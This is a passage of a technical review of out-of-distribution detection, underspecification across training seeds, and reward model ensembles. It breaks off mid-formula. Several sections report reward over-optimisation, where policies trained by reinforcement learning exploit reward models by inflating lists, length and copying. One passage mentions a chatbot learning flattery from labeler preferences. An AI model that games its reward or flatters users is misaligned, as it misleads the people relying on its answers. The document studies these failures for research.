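The description of a shift should include whether the correct answers follow the same rule as before. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) uses this distinction to separate kinds of OOD sample. A blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so the rule that connects images to labels hasn't changed. With preferences, the rule itself may change. If Welsh speakers want shorter answers than English speakers do, a reward model could apply its English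 standards perfectly to Welsh answers and still score them inaccurately. Farquhar and Gal offer researchers a template for stating which shifts a result covers.

Named test sets also become less informative with repeated use. *The true test dataset for a generalised task*, a LessWrong post, points out that a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model to do well on a shifted test set ends up fitting the new distribution too. The post recommends keeping several such sets in reserve and using each sparingly. It cites 2018 work by Lake and Baroni on a small language of commands, in which models did very well on randomly chosen test commands but failed badly when particular kinds of command were held out for testing.

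Results on named shifts don't support a general conclusion about OOD inputs. Success on Welsh questions and on misspelled ones doesn't imply success on legal ones. If experimenters could draw shifts at random from a population, the ordinary statistical guarantee would apply again, and 59 successes in a row would give 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 5% of the shifts in that population. But nobody has a list of all possible shifts with a probability for each, and any such list would rest on assumptions about which changes are likely, much as Wolpert's average rests on assumptions about targets.

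A developer also can't use a named shift alone to classify a message from a new user. The developer may know that the model does well on English questions and badly on Welsh legal ones, but a message that mixes English and Welsh, and is partly about eggs and partly about a tenancy, has no label showing which test result applies. The developer would need a detector to decide from the message alone.

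## Whether unfamiliar inputs can be detected

If a chatbot could detect questions that its training feedback did not cover, it could decline to answer them, pass them to a person or ask the user for more information. This would limit the harm from unstable answers and unsupported confidence, even if the answers got no better. But developers usually have to build the detector from familiar examples alone, because they don't know what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

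### What a detector has to achieve

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat detection as a learning problem. The training examples come from a familiar distribution, and each has one of $K$ labels. In use, a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs comes from another distribution that the learner has never seen. The detector must give each familiar input its correct label and give every other input an extra label that means "unfamiliar". The overall error of a rule $h$ is

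$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ its error on unfamiliar ones. Nobody tells the learner $\alpha$. Detection is learnable, for a given class of rules and a given collection of possible pairs of distributions, if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule in the class as the training sample grows. The rate of improvement has to hold for every pair in the collection.

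This setup defines an unfamiliar input by its source, so the same text can be familiar on one occasion and unfamiliar on another. Suppose both distributions always produce the egg question. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the best rule calls the question familiar and is wrong 10% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 90%, the best rule calls it unfamiliar and is also wrong 10% of the time. The training data are identical in the two cases, so a detector has the same probability $p$ of calling the question familiar in both. Its error rate exceeds the best possible by $0.8(1-p)$ in the first case and $0.8p$ in the second, so the excess is 0.4 or more in at least one of them. Fang and colleagues prove that when the collection includes every possible pair, detection isn't learnable for any class that offers more than one way of dividing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

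That result needn't worry developers much, since a chatbot can answer the egg question whoever asks it. Fang and colleagues prove a result that is harder to dismiss, because it assumes that the two distributions never produce the same input. Ordinary classification is learnable when the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. They show that a finite VC dimension isn't enough for detection if the rules can reject any given input and there is no limit to how many they can accept.

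They also find conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can handle both familiar and unfamiliar inputs well. For each familiar distribution, the rule must come close to the best possible both at labelling familiar inputs and at rejecting unfamiliar ones, whichever unfamiliar distribution they come from. A developer who trains on English questions and knows that any unfamiliar inputs will be in Welsh can meet this condition by rejecting Welsh, but a developer who has to allow for any kind of input can't meet it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

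They also prove that for fully connected networks, when the distributions don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. A chatbot's possible inputs are finite, but there are so many that this offers little practical reassurance.

### When the number of examples can vary

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri relax this definition's requirement of uniform learnability, that a single sample size be large enough for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the number of examples depend on the pair. The algorithm must eventually stop with a good enough rule, but the developer can't know in advance how many examples it will need.

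| What the developer may assume | Uniformly learnable? | Non-uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | If the familiar region has a known maximum size | Yes |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | If the familiar region has a known maximum size | Yes |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
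| As in the row above, and familiar inputs have a density | Not with two or more features | Yes |

A detector can succeed when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every input that the familiar distribution can produce. A detector that accepts exactly those inputs within $\tau$ of some training example will never accept an unfamiliar input. Its only mistakes are false alarms on familiar inputs that lie more than $\tau$ from every training example.

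More examples make false alarms rarer. If $M$ cells, each less than $\tau$ across, cover the familiar region, a cell with probability $p$ adds at most $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected rate of false alarms after $n$ examples. This is never more than $1/(en)$, so the total is at most $M/(en)$. With two features and ten divisions of each, $M$ is 100, and 33,000 examples keep the rate below about 0.1%. With ten features, $M$ is 10 billion, and guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% would take about 74 billion examples. If the familiar region has no known maximum size, no single $M$ is large enough for every case, and only the non-uniform guarantee holds.

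Garov and Chaudhuri therefore soften the negative results for regions of unknown size, provided there is a gap or a smooth density. But they strengthen the negative result that assumes only no overlap. Fang and colleagues had proved it for classes of rules with limited capacity, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a richer class doesn't help, even non-uniformly. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm keeps its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case. When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything.

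Like the no-free-lunch theorem, these impossibility results concern the worst case in a large collection, so a detector may still do well on the shifts a developer actually meets. The positive results require the developer to know $\tau$ beforehand and to measure it in suitable features. The training data does not determine the threshold or the features, which was also the problem with defining unfamiliarity by distance.

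### How detectors score inputs

Practical detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers often measure them by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, on the assumption that a network is less confident about things it was not trained on. Other detectors measure distance in the features of the network's last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features $e$ with the average $\mu_c$ for each class:

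$$d^2=\min_c\,(e-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary within classes. If the features are uncorrelated, a displacement of 1 along a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds 0.25 to $d^2$, but the same displacement along a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 100.

Likelihood-based methods model the inputs themselves and flag those with low probability. In 2019, Nalisnick and co-authors found that such a model assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. Better generative models haven't removed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a much newer image generator, also failed as a detector.

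A more accurate model of familiar inputs can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. In a simple case from the same paper, familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar numbers have mean 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, rates larger numbers as more unusual and gets about 0.92. Choosing this model deliberately would require knowing that the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger.

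### Dogs that look like cats

Li and colleagues argue that a better score can't detect unfamiliar inputs if the network never learned the features that distinguish them. They trained a ResNet-18 image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network could separate cats from vehicles without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily.

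They tested four networks trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) on three sets of unfamiliar images to find out how much of the error comes from the network and how much from the score. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with these examples, which a real detector doesn't have, the oracle couldn't clearly separate the harder sets from the familiar images.

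They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the features that best distinguished a given unfamiliar set. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so the networks contained useful information that the ordinary detector couldn't use. But features chosen for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect can't choose the right features.

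Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. Their oracle was linear, and a curved boundary might make fewer errors.

Confidence scores were too high for many unfamiliar images and too low for some familiar ones. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar photographs that showed objects from several classes received low confidence scores, and the AUROC for separating them from one unfamiliar set was only about 0.6.

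They also tested BART, a language model that had learned to judge, with 96.3% accuracy, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On two other collections of sentence pairs, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs accepted more than 95% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones, so it barely separated the two. However, one of those collections, SNLI, uses the same task with different sentences. If BART judges most of the SNLI pairs correctly, failing to flag them does little harm.

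The usual remedies help only partly. Training a network to be uncertain about a sample of unfamiliar images improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' test sets, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled. Larger networks learned more distinguishing features, though slowly. The oracle still had an error of over 5% on the hardest unfamiliar set, even when it used features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data.

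### Dependence on the training recipe

How a network was trained can also affect whether a detector that uses its outputs or features succeeds. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 image networks and eight sets of unfamiliar images. All the networks used the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained on ImageNet, but with different training recipes.

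Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs only up to about 76% accuracy, the level reached by the standard training recipe. Many researchers had assumed that the relationship held generally. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 beyond it. With more than 9,000 scores, the second correlation is statistically significant, but it is so weak that accuracy above 76% is almost useless for predicting detection performance.

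The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the network or the detector did alone. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%. Some detectors, such as ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, did very well with the standard recipe but much worse with newer recipes that change the activations they rely on.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether detectors just pick out the classifier's mistakes. A detector that uses the highest class probability partly does. Its AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones was about 0.91 when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but 0.68 when it had misclassified them. GRAM, a detector based on statistics from many layers, scored about 0.90 in both cases.

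Developers may be able to predict which detectors suit a network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used eight measurements of a trained network's last layer, such as how tightly its features cluster by class, to recommend a shortlist of detectors. They fitted this method on one architecture and tested it on another. The gap in performance between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available detector was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. This comparison favors the shortlist, because a developer would still have to work out which detector on it is best.

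Feedback training also affects a language model's confidence. Plaut and his collaborators gave multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. As earlier work had found, when models without chat training gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. Chat models' probabilities didn't match their accuracy in this way, and the match was no better in more capable chat models. Yet in both kinds of model, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this relationship grew stronger with capability. For example, if a model gave 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one, its probabilities would be misleading, but a threshold of 85% would catch all its mistakes. Chat training seems to distort information about uncertainty without destroying it, at least on questions with one right answer.

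### Refusing to answer

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee that holds for any test distribution, however strange, by letting the classifier refuse. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution, $f$ the correct rule and $S$ the set of inputs that the classifier $h$ agrees to answer. They require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

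$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\;+\;\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }x\in S]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The classifier must rarely refuse familiar inputs and rarely give wrong answers on unfamiliar ones. It may refuse as many unfamiliar inputs as it needs to.

To achieve this, the learner needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs. If it saw inputs only one at a time, an adversary could find one input that the learner gets wrong and repeat it, and each copy would look ordinary. In a batch, the copies form a suspiciously dense cluster. The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues trains the rule $h$ in the normal way, then searches for another rule that agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two rules differ, and searches again.

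Suppose this procedure is applied to the linear reward model, which scores facts and errors, and the test batch contains many comparisons between a Welsh answer and an English one. A rule that adds 10 points for Welsh agrees with the original model on all the English training data but reverses many of these comparisons, so the algorithm refuses them. It still answers comparisons between long English answers, because the training data fix the weights for facts and errors.

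The guarantee requires giving up some accuracy as well as refusing some inputs. For rules with VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms, instead of the usual $d/n$. With $d=100$ and $n=33{,}000$, these are about 5.5% and 0.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate. For a large network, $d$ can exceed $n$, which makes the bound uninformative.

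The number of refusals depends on how different the new inputs are:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\notin S]\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]+\|P-Q\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. If the only change is that cooking questions rise from 1% to 2% of requests, refusals increase by at most one percentage point. If training included no Welsh and every new request is in Welsh, the distance is 1, and the classifier may refuse everything, which would make it reliable but of little use to Welsh speakers. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven refusals can be harmful, and recommend more diverse training data in such cases.

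Noise is a serious problem for preference data. If even the best rule has an error rate of $\eta$, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and refusals together stay below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. A perfect rule would still disagree with InstructGPT's labelers about 16% of the time, so $\sqrt{\eta}$ would be about 0.4. The theorem also assumes that the correct rule stays the same, so it guarantees nothing if Welsh speakers want different answers.

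A chatbot must usually reply before a batch has accumulated, but a developer could run the check each night and review the flagged conversations. Dziedzic and colleagues report a proof that their procedure, which tests images one at a time, also satisfies the definition. The proof presumably relies on further assumptions, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that even simple classes of rules need unlabelled test examples.

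### Asking for help

Refusing to act on an unfamiliar input is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Plaut proposes that a system in an unfamiliar situation should ask a mentor for help and act cautiously until it arrives. He and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent avoided every obstacle but ran past the coin to the right wall.

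They then let the agent ask for help, after which an expert played the rest of the level. With a good detector, the agent should ask mainly on levels where it would otherwise fail, and so do better than an agent that asks equally often on randomly chosen levels. Two standard detectors, one based on an ensemble of models and one on distance from the training data, did no better than random. Asking when the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold worked moderately well. Asking at random moments during play also worked moderately well, probably because an agent that has not finished after a long time is likely to need help. Plaut points out that asking at random moments works only because running to the wall does no damage. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, help might arrive too late.

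The theory is more encouraging. Plaut and his collaborators prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even where mistakes are irreparable. Over $T$ steps, both the lost reward and the number of requests grow more slowly than $T$. But the proof assumes that what the agent learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to those it has met. Measuring similarity is the hardest part, and the CoinRun results suggest that existing detectors are far from providing such a measure.

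Language models can also act on written instructions to be careful. In another experiment, Plaut's group gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information. A language model graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The average safety score rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment didn't compare these prompts with a general instruction to be safe, so the improvement may not come from quitting itself. The experiment measured caution about risky tasks, which may be familiar to the model, rather than detection of unfamiliar inputs.

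### Uncertainty in reward models

A reward model has no classes, so a developer can't directly apply the usual methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. The nearest equivalent to class confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that one answer beats another. Like class confidence, it doesn't reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar, since a value of 50% might mean only that two familiar answers are equally good.

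A better estimate asks how firmly the comparisons determine the difference in score. In the linear reward model, let $z$ be the difference in features between two answers. For a large sample, the variance of the estimated difference in score is approximately

$$z^{\top}\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}z$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that one particular answer wins. Suppose half of 33,000 comparisons differ by one fact and half by one error. An English answer with 500 facts and 40 errors then scores 960 points above an empty answer, with a standard error of about 12, so there is no real doubt about which is better. If we add a feature for Welsh, the comparisons provide no information about its weight, and the variance of any difference between a Welsh and an English answer is infinite. Distance from the nearest training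 example gave the opposite impression.

Li and colleagues object to using uncertainty about a model's parameters to detect unfamiliar inputs, because unlimited familiar data would eliminate this uncertainty even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this on a small image classifier. In the linear reward model, however, more English comparisons would reduce uncertainty about the weights for facts and errors but leave uncertainty about the Welsh weight unchanged. The objection is strongest when the aim is to determine where an input came from. When the aim is to decide whether to ask a labeler, whether the existing judgments determine the answer matters more.

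The estimate can still miss errors that the reward model cannot represent. For example, if labelers tire of facts after the first fifty, the standard error is still 12. The calculation is also impractical for large networks, so developers often use the disagreement between several separately trained reward models instead.

A failure like the one with dogs probably occurs in reward models too. An uncertainty estimate based on features that ignore an answer's language would treat Welsh answers like English ones. The problem could be milder than in the small image network, because a reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned to distinguish Welsh from English. We can't determine how much milder from the AUROC figures for images.

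Optimisation makes detection harder in one way, because it moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, whereas the images in a benchmark have not been selected like this. But it also produces the large batch of unlabelled test inputs that Goldwasser and colleagues' method requires, since the policy's own answers can serve as that batch. In the one-in-a-million example, a program that compared the optimised policy's answers with the preference data would easily detect the strange ones, if its features could represent what was strange about them. The developer could then send some of those answers to labelers.

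## Experiments with repeated training and changed test inputs

Researchers can train the same system many times on the same data to test whether chance decides what the data leaves open. If the copies agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones, the data didn't determine their answers to the unfamiliar ones. Researchers can also train a system once and change the test inputs. This measures how much accuracy and confidence drop, but not whether another training run would have made the same mistakes.

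### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment with repeated training, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 started from the same pretrained BERT and saw the same examples, but they differed in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. BERT is tiny by current standards, and the copies learned from correct labels, not preferences.

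Every copy labeled between 83.6% and 84.8% of new examples from the training distribution correctly. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Two classifiers this accurate would agree on about 72% if their errors were independent, so the copies mostly made the same mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second uses only words from the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy averaged 19% and ranged from 0% to 66%. On pairs where the first sentence contained a noun with a prepositional phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

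The copies varied this widely on only one of HANS's six main categories and performed fairly consistently on the other five. Nearly all of them did well where the shortcut happened to give the right answer, but none scored above 4% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". The same 100 models therefore succeeded reliably on some unfamiliar sentences, failed reliably on others and varied widely on the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs must be unstable.

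McCoy and colleagues think that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support from Juneja and co-authors, who found that the copies that handled word overlap relatively well and the copies that failed on it lay in separate basins, meaning regions of low training error with higher error between them. McCoy and colleagues suggest reducing the variation by using a learner with a stronger inductive bias or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

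HANS's designers chose its sentences because shortcuts fail on them, and the test doesn't measure how often such sentences come up in use. A copy of the model that scores 0% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects might therefore rarely receive one in use.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and their terms are still used. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Ordinary testing doesn't distinguish these models, so the developer gets one of them more or less arbitrarily, even if the procedure could have returned a better one.

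They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, and one image classifier learned to rely on the ink. Because the ink did predict the label, every retrained copy should learn to use it. A chatbot that learns to flatter because labelers slightly favour flattery is also a structural failure. If the problem is underspecification, identically trained copies should instead have different faults.

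D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from different random starting points. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of photographs. They tested both on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on altered ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
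|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviations are in percentage points. For ResNet-50, accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much on images with altered brightness.

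Copies of a network can have similar average accuracy and still disagree on many individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs, although their average scores on ObjectNet were almost the same. For BiT, a larger network trained on broader data, the figures were 6% and 25%. The BiT copies agreed more even though the spread in accuracy was wider on two of the four shifted test sets. Network size and training data may not explain all of the added agreement, because the BiT copies also shared their pretraining, which would by itself make them more alike than the ResNet-50 copies, which shared nothing.

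A larger model doesn't always give more consistent results across training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Part of this spread comes from which sentences happened to be in the test set. The estimated standard deviations on an unlimited test set are 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model's runs did differ in quality. The test inputs were familiar, so variation between runs can't be used to define unfamiliarity.

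Chance can also enter during pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of a larger BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. The similarity task didn't require a model to learn the associations, and some models relied on them much more than others.

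### Reward models that differ only in random seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The reward models for two of the tasks learned from human comparisons, in one task between summaries of Reddit posts and in the other between replies from a helpful assistant. The third task was to write news summaries that were faithful to the article, and its reward models learned from labels on single examples.

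Comparisons don't determine each prompt's offset $c(x)$, so the scores of different reward models aren't directly comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

On familiar data the models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). They could still have disagreed on individual pairs, since two models can each get 71% right and be wrong about different comparisons.

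Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of optimisation by using one reward model to pick the best of several summaries and then scoring that summary with the other reward models. The table gives the average scores for the largest models.

| Number of summaries to pick from | Score from the model that picked | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
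|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model picked from 64 summaries, its score rose by 2.21. For the same summaries, the rise was 1.68 (76% as large) under reward models with different pretraining, and 89% as large under models with the same pretraining as the one that picked. This suggests that most of the improvement was real.

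The figure is still 76% when there are only two summaries to pick from, and best-of-two sampling stays very close to the reference policy. So the models probably already had most of this disagreement about ordinary summaries, and best-of-$N$ sampling exposed it by picking whichever summary one model scored highest.

The disagreement did grow during reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries at intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining.

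Larger reward models didn't agree with each other more than smaller ones did. Models with different pretraining confirmed about 80% of the improvement at the smallest size and 76% at the largest. Two of the smallest models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 in 59% of cases, but two of the largest did so in only 43%. Different picks do no harm if several summaries are equally good, so the scores are better evidence than the picks.

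A developer who repeats only the feedback stage, starting each time from the same pretrained model, would see less variation than one who also repeats pretraining. The smaller variation isn't necessarily reassuring, because the models may share an error inherited from pretraining.

### What ensembles catch and miss

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. Each member of a pretraining ensemble had a different pretraining seed, while members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

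With the largest models and 64 Reddit summaries to choose from, a single reward model's choice beat a summary from the reference policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The fine-tuning ensemble raised this to 87.3% and the pretraining ensemble to 90.0%. Using a larger model helped about as much as using an ensemble, since an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining reached 85.0%, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model.

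Ensembles helped most when the reward model was weak and optimisation was strong. The next table shows the average score the larger judging model gave to assistant replies after reinforcement learning at two strengths of the KL penalty. The ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Reward used in training | 220 million parameters, β = 0.05 | 220 million parameters, β = 0.025 | 3 billion parameters, β = 0.05 | 3 billion parameters, β = 0.025 |
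|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 | 2.02 | 2.32 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 | 2.20 | 2.55 |

Halving the penalty made the replies worse when the reward models were small, a case of over-optimisation, but better when the reward models were large. Larger reward models helped protect against over-optimisation even though their scores didn't agree more closely with one another. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, also rated the ensembles' results higher, but its ratings showed more cases where further optimisation made the outputs worse.

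Eisenstein and colleagues also tried more cautious ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the average. These methods resemble the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. They did slightly better than the plain average for the smallest models on Reddit summaries, but otherwise the plain average usually did as well or better.

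The ensembles failed where their members shared an error. In the assistant data, lists made up about 8% of both the replies labelers preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries from models trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because including fewer details leaves fewer chances for error.

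An ensemble signals uncertainty only when its members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data. If they do, a developer who retrained the reward model would get much the same long summaries each time. Part of this may be what D'Amour and colleagues call structural, since labelers did slightly prefer longer summaries and more copying. Nothing in the comparisons supported the preference for lists, so it must have come from the models' inductive bias, including what they learned in pretraining.

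Training five models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for ways to get diversity with less. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model built from several specialised parts, surveys these attempts. Some researchers attach several small scoring layers to one shared network. Others train several sets of small weight adjustments to the network (known as LoRA), which one comparison found more effective against over-optimisation than separate scoring layers. A third group averages the weights of reward models trained under different conditions, so only one model has to run. These methods mostly vary the fine-tuning, but the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that much of the useful diversity comes from pretraining.

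### Translated and scrambled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed the inputs to a single reward model that had learned to compare English summaries. They used machine translation to put the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They then measured the model's accuracy and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

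| Prompt (the post) | Responses (the summaries) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the post had little effect, but translating the summaries lowered the model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7% and made it more overconfident. Accuracy was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, and it was similar across languages, at 65.5% for French, 65.2% for German and 66.4% for Spanish. LeVine and colleagues suspect that pretraining on many languages had taught the model to represent a French sentence much like its English equivalent. If so, this is modest evidence that pretraining can help a reward model judge inputs that the preference data don't cover.

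The measured drop in accuracy could overestimate or underestimate instability. Machine translation may have blurred real differences between summaries, which would make some of the original judgments wrong for the translated pairs. But accuracy reflects only the net change in correct rankings. If translation reversed the ranking of 20% of pairs, and a third of those reversals corrected an earlier mistake, accuracy would fall by only about 7 points.

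LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words with an adjustable probability. At 25%, a question about whether a relationship could be fixed became one about a "juryman vasty relationship". The model was most overconfident when they scrambled the summaries lightly, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they scrambled the summaries heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on ordinary English.

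Even random posts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. A model that can often pick the better summary without a readable post must be scoring the summaries partly on their own features, perhaps fluency or length. Such a model is stable when the prompt changes only because its scores depend too little on the prompt. LeVine and colleagues don't claim that users would type anything like their scrambled text, and when the scrambling is heavy, it is unclear whether the original preference still holds.

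They also tried to detect the changed inputs from the two scores alone, using

$$-\log\left(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}\right)$$

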